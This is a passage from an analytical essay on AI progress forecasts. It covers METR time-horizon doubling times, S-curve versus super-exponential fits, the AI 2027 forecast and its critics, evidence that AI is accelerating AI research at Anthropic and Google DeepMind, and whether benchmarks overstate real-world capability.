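A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

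METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Each comes with full instructions, and a program can score the result. The people METR hires know as little about the background as the AI does, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might be much quicker. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored as a whole.

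These problems affect the horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

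An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

### One step up, or many?

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave separate doubling times for recent models. These doubling times seem to show the horizon growing faster and faster.

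| Models released | METR's doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate | Doubling time after a single change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times | 5.1 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times | 3.7 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times | 3 months |

But the three periods overlap, since each one includes all the later models. The last column shows a hypothetical horizon that doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025. Its growth sped up only once, yet its average doubling time also falls from row to row, because the slow years make up less of each period. METR's figures therefore fit continuing acceleration, but they also roughly fit a single increase in the growth rate.

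Comparing doubling times across separate periods is a better test. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This looks more like steady acceleration. But METR measures only a handful of leading models a year, so one unusually good model can change that year's figure a lot.

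The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks, compared with 131 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

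By early 2026 the best models were also close to the limit of what METR could measure. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new doubling time is about half METR's original seven months but slightly longer than the 2.9 months METR had found for models since 2024. Because the tasks have changed, the increase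 doesn't show that growth has slowed, but the latest figure gives no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

### Does an S-curve fit better?

In METR's March 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The comparison used models from 2019 to March 2025, so it excluded most of the later speed-up. METR saw no slowdown, so it didn't favour a logistic curve. As with the earlier example of two ceilings, small differences in the early data would lead to very different forecasts.

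Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fair. They measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% counts as much as mistaking a one-minute horizon for 16 minutes. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and a short stretch of an exponential is easily mistaken for the middle of an S-curve.

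Later models have already exceeded this curve's ceiling. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling was between three and four hours. The fit left out Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had measured a horizon of almost five hours, with a very wide margin of error. In February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate, and even the low end is well above the ceiling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered this much too conservative.

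Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. A product's relative growth rate is the sum of its factors' relative growth rates, so the doubling time can shrink when a new technology starts to multiply the effect of an old one, then lengthen as each matures. This would explain a single increase in the growth rate even if AI did not speed up AI research.

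In this model, the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update still found some capabilities improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau on this schedule, though only four months had passed. Ge and colleagues offered the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and said that another breakthrough could delay it.

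### Doublings that each take 10% less time

The writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, went in the opposite direction. They gave a weight of 45% to super-exponential growth in the time horizon, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the next takes 6.3 and the one after that 5.67, and the whole infinite series adds up to

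7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

The next table follows a system that starts with a one-hour horizon, counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Doublings | Months, if each takes 10% less time | Months, if each takes seven | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.7 | 35 | 32 hours |
| 10 | 45.6 | 70 | 6 months |
| 20 | 61.5 | 140 | 520 years |
| 30 | 67.0 | 210 | 540,000 years |
| Infinitely many | 70 | Never | Infinite |

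The date when the horizon reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink, not on the starting level. A one-second horizon would reach infinity on the same day as a one-month horizon if the first doubling took seven months for both and later doubling times shrank at the same rate.

The forecasters had reasons to expect something like this. Very long tasks all depend on much the same skills, such as planning, breaking a project into parts and noticing mistakes. A system that can do tasks that take a person ten years has probably mastered these skills, so it should soon manage tasks of any length. They also argued that an AI system generally much more capable than people would outperform them on tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon can go from a few hours to infinity in a finite time only if the doublings speed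 up at some point.

An infinite horizon is no more of a problem than the infinity in the first section's example of a machine that stops breaking down, because a finite amount of skill may be enough to succeed at tasks of every length. The horizon could therefore become infinite without meeting Ord's condition that generation times must shrink towards zero.

But the argument doesn't show when the doublings speed up. The horizon could grow exponentially until it reached fifty years and then shoot up within months, or each doubling since 2025 could have taken 10% less time than the one before. Both fit the forecasters' reasoning equally well, but they give very different dates.

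#### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, arguing that the model gave super-exponential growth too much weight and fitted past horizons poorly when run backwards. The writer added that many different curves fit the same few data points, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or evidence behind it.

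The forecasters accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that many curves fit the data, blamed their model's poor fit to the past largely on a bug in their code, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. After corrections from titotal and another critic, one forecaster's median date for a superhuman coder (an AI system that can do everything a leading company's best engineer can do) moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. But the forecasters defended the idea that each doubling takes less time than the last, and said they should have given it a probability higher than 45%. They also argued that people have to plan for the future somehow, and that an imperfect model is better than intuition alone.

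It is reasonable to expect doubling times to shrink eventually, but the data available in 2025 couldn't show how fast. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the first five doublings take 31.7 months instead of 28.7. A forecaster with noisy data could hardly notice this three-month difference, yet it moves the asymptote from 70 months to 140. A June 2026 study of tasks that AI systems did without written reasoning also found that the date of a hyperbola's asymptote was highly sensitive to noise.

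Early results were also behind the super-exponential line in *AI 2027*. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the line reached four hours at the end of 2025. The horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months to catch up.

### Two scales for the same models

AI models form a nearly straight line on a popular chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. The same models form a steep curve on another popular chart, which plots METR's time horizon on a linear scale.

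The statistics behind the time horizon explain the difference. Suppose a model has ability α, and p is its chance of success at a task that takes people a time t. A simple version of METR's method assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where β is the same for all models. At the 50% horizon, p is one half and the left-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. Each time ability rises by β, the horizon doubles. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially.

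*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this relationship on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It let a task's difficulty depend more flexibly on its length and estimated each model's ability separately. After rescaling, these abilities nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the choice of unit, as with the chess ratings discussed earlier.

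The time horizon has the more intuitive unit, but equal multiples of it don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that among longer tasks, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply. A sudden jump in the horizon could therefore occur because AI had become much better or because the next tasks were hardly any harder.

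A change of speed is easier to compare across the two scales than the shape of the curve. If the ability line becomes twice as steep, the time horizon's doubling time halves. If the line then stays straight at the new slope, the horizon grows exponentially again. The horizon grows super-exponentially only if the ability line keeps getting steeper, without levelling off at some maximum slope.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

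The best evidence that progress has recently sped up comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on the company's version of the Epoch index. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

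METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

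When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, part of its apparent acceleration isn't real.

The estimate compares one period with another, so it can show that progress sped up but not whether the pace was still rising within the last year. Some or all of the apparent speed-up may also be a one-time jump in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's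 chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also matched the data quite well. On that reading, AI progress has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

#### What a doubled pace requires

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capabilities depend on computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software must supply all the extra growth. To double total growth, software has to grow three times as fast as before if it used to provide half of the total, or two and a half times as fast if it used to provide two-thirds.

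Researchers also need computers for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- or threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easier ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about twelvefold. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but one comes from a rough model and the other from people's impressions of their own productivity.

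The same calculation shows that a doubled pace won't necessarily lead to an explosion. If ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace at twice its old level.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly separates the two questions. He now thinks AI will take over AI research much sooner than he had believed, because better models have turned out to supply far more useful research labour. But he is only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate by itself. The doubled pace rules out the view that a lack of computers for experiments already prevents any large speed-up, but this bottleneck could still arise later, when AI labour is plentiful and experiments are still slow and expensive.

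#### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.) All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

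Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They take the surprise as a reason for urgency. It is also a reason to be careful with the model, and they say they haven't reached a firm conclusion about where it went wrong. The new dates aren't independent evidence either, because METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on them.

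The simplest projection extends the recent pace in a straight line and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Doubting that AI progress is super-exponential is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the forecast. Its weaker part is the assumption that progress on a measurable index will carry over to everything a researcher does.

#### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

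A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may conflict, or the situation may have changed in between, but both could also be true. Chip makers needed more and more researchers just to keep Moore's law going, and AI may likewise be doing a growing share of the work needed to keep progress at its old pace.

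### Do the benchmarks exaggerate?

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is far less capable in real work than the benchmark curves imply. He converts models' scores on the Epoch index into METR time horizons and compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He puts the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than a hundred times too high. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, his conversion gives 26.7 hours, compared with internal estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

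Even a gap this large is weak evidence about the growth rate. If the horizon for real work is always 1/41 as long as the benchmark horizon, it doubles just as often and reaches any given length 5.4 doublings later, or about 19 months at METR's latest estimate of the doubling time. METR has also found that horizons in different subjects differ greatly in length but grow exponentially in much the same way.

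Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If that continued, AI would be improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmarks, and the benchmark's doubling time would be a poor guide to that slower progress. But four months is a short time to measure a trend, only about one doubling at METR's pace.

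Naam answers three objections from his critics. One is that the Epoch index may not be the right basis for the comparison. This could matter because the 26.7-hour figure was converted from another scale and is beyond the range that METR could measure reliably for most of 2026. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case its models might do much better on real work. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can tell.

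The remaining objection is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, for example because the AI can't get the information they require. A few such tasks can shorten an 80% horizon drastically. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only when they are very short. If more than 20% are impossible at every length, the model has no 80% horizon, however good it is at the rest. This could explain much of the gap, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the gap grew, unless the mix of tasks changed. Impossible tasks would also limit AI's usefulness if real work is full of tasks that it can't do for lack of information.

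METR's November update also suggests that AI is weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As Newsroom America explains, companies have made AI much better at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which is harder to do when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a research direction is that kind of task. If AI remains poor at it, people will still have to choose the directions, and their judgement could become the slow step in a loop that is otherwise speeding up.
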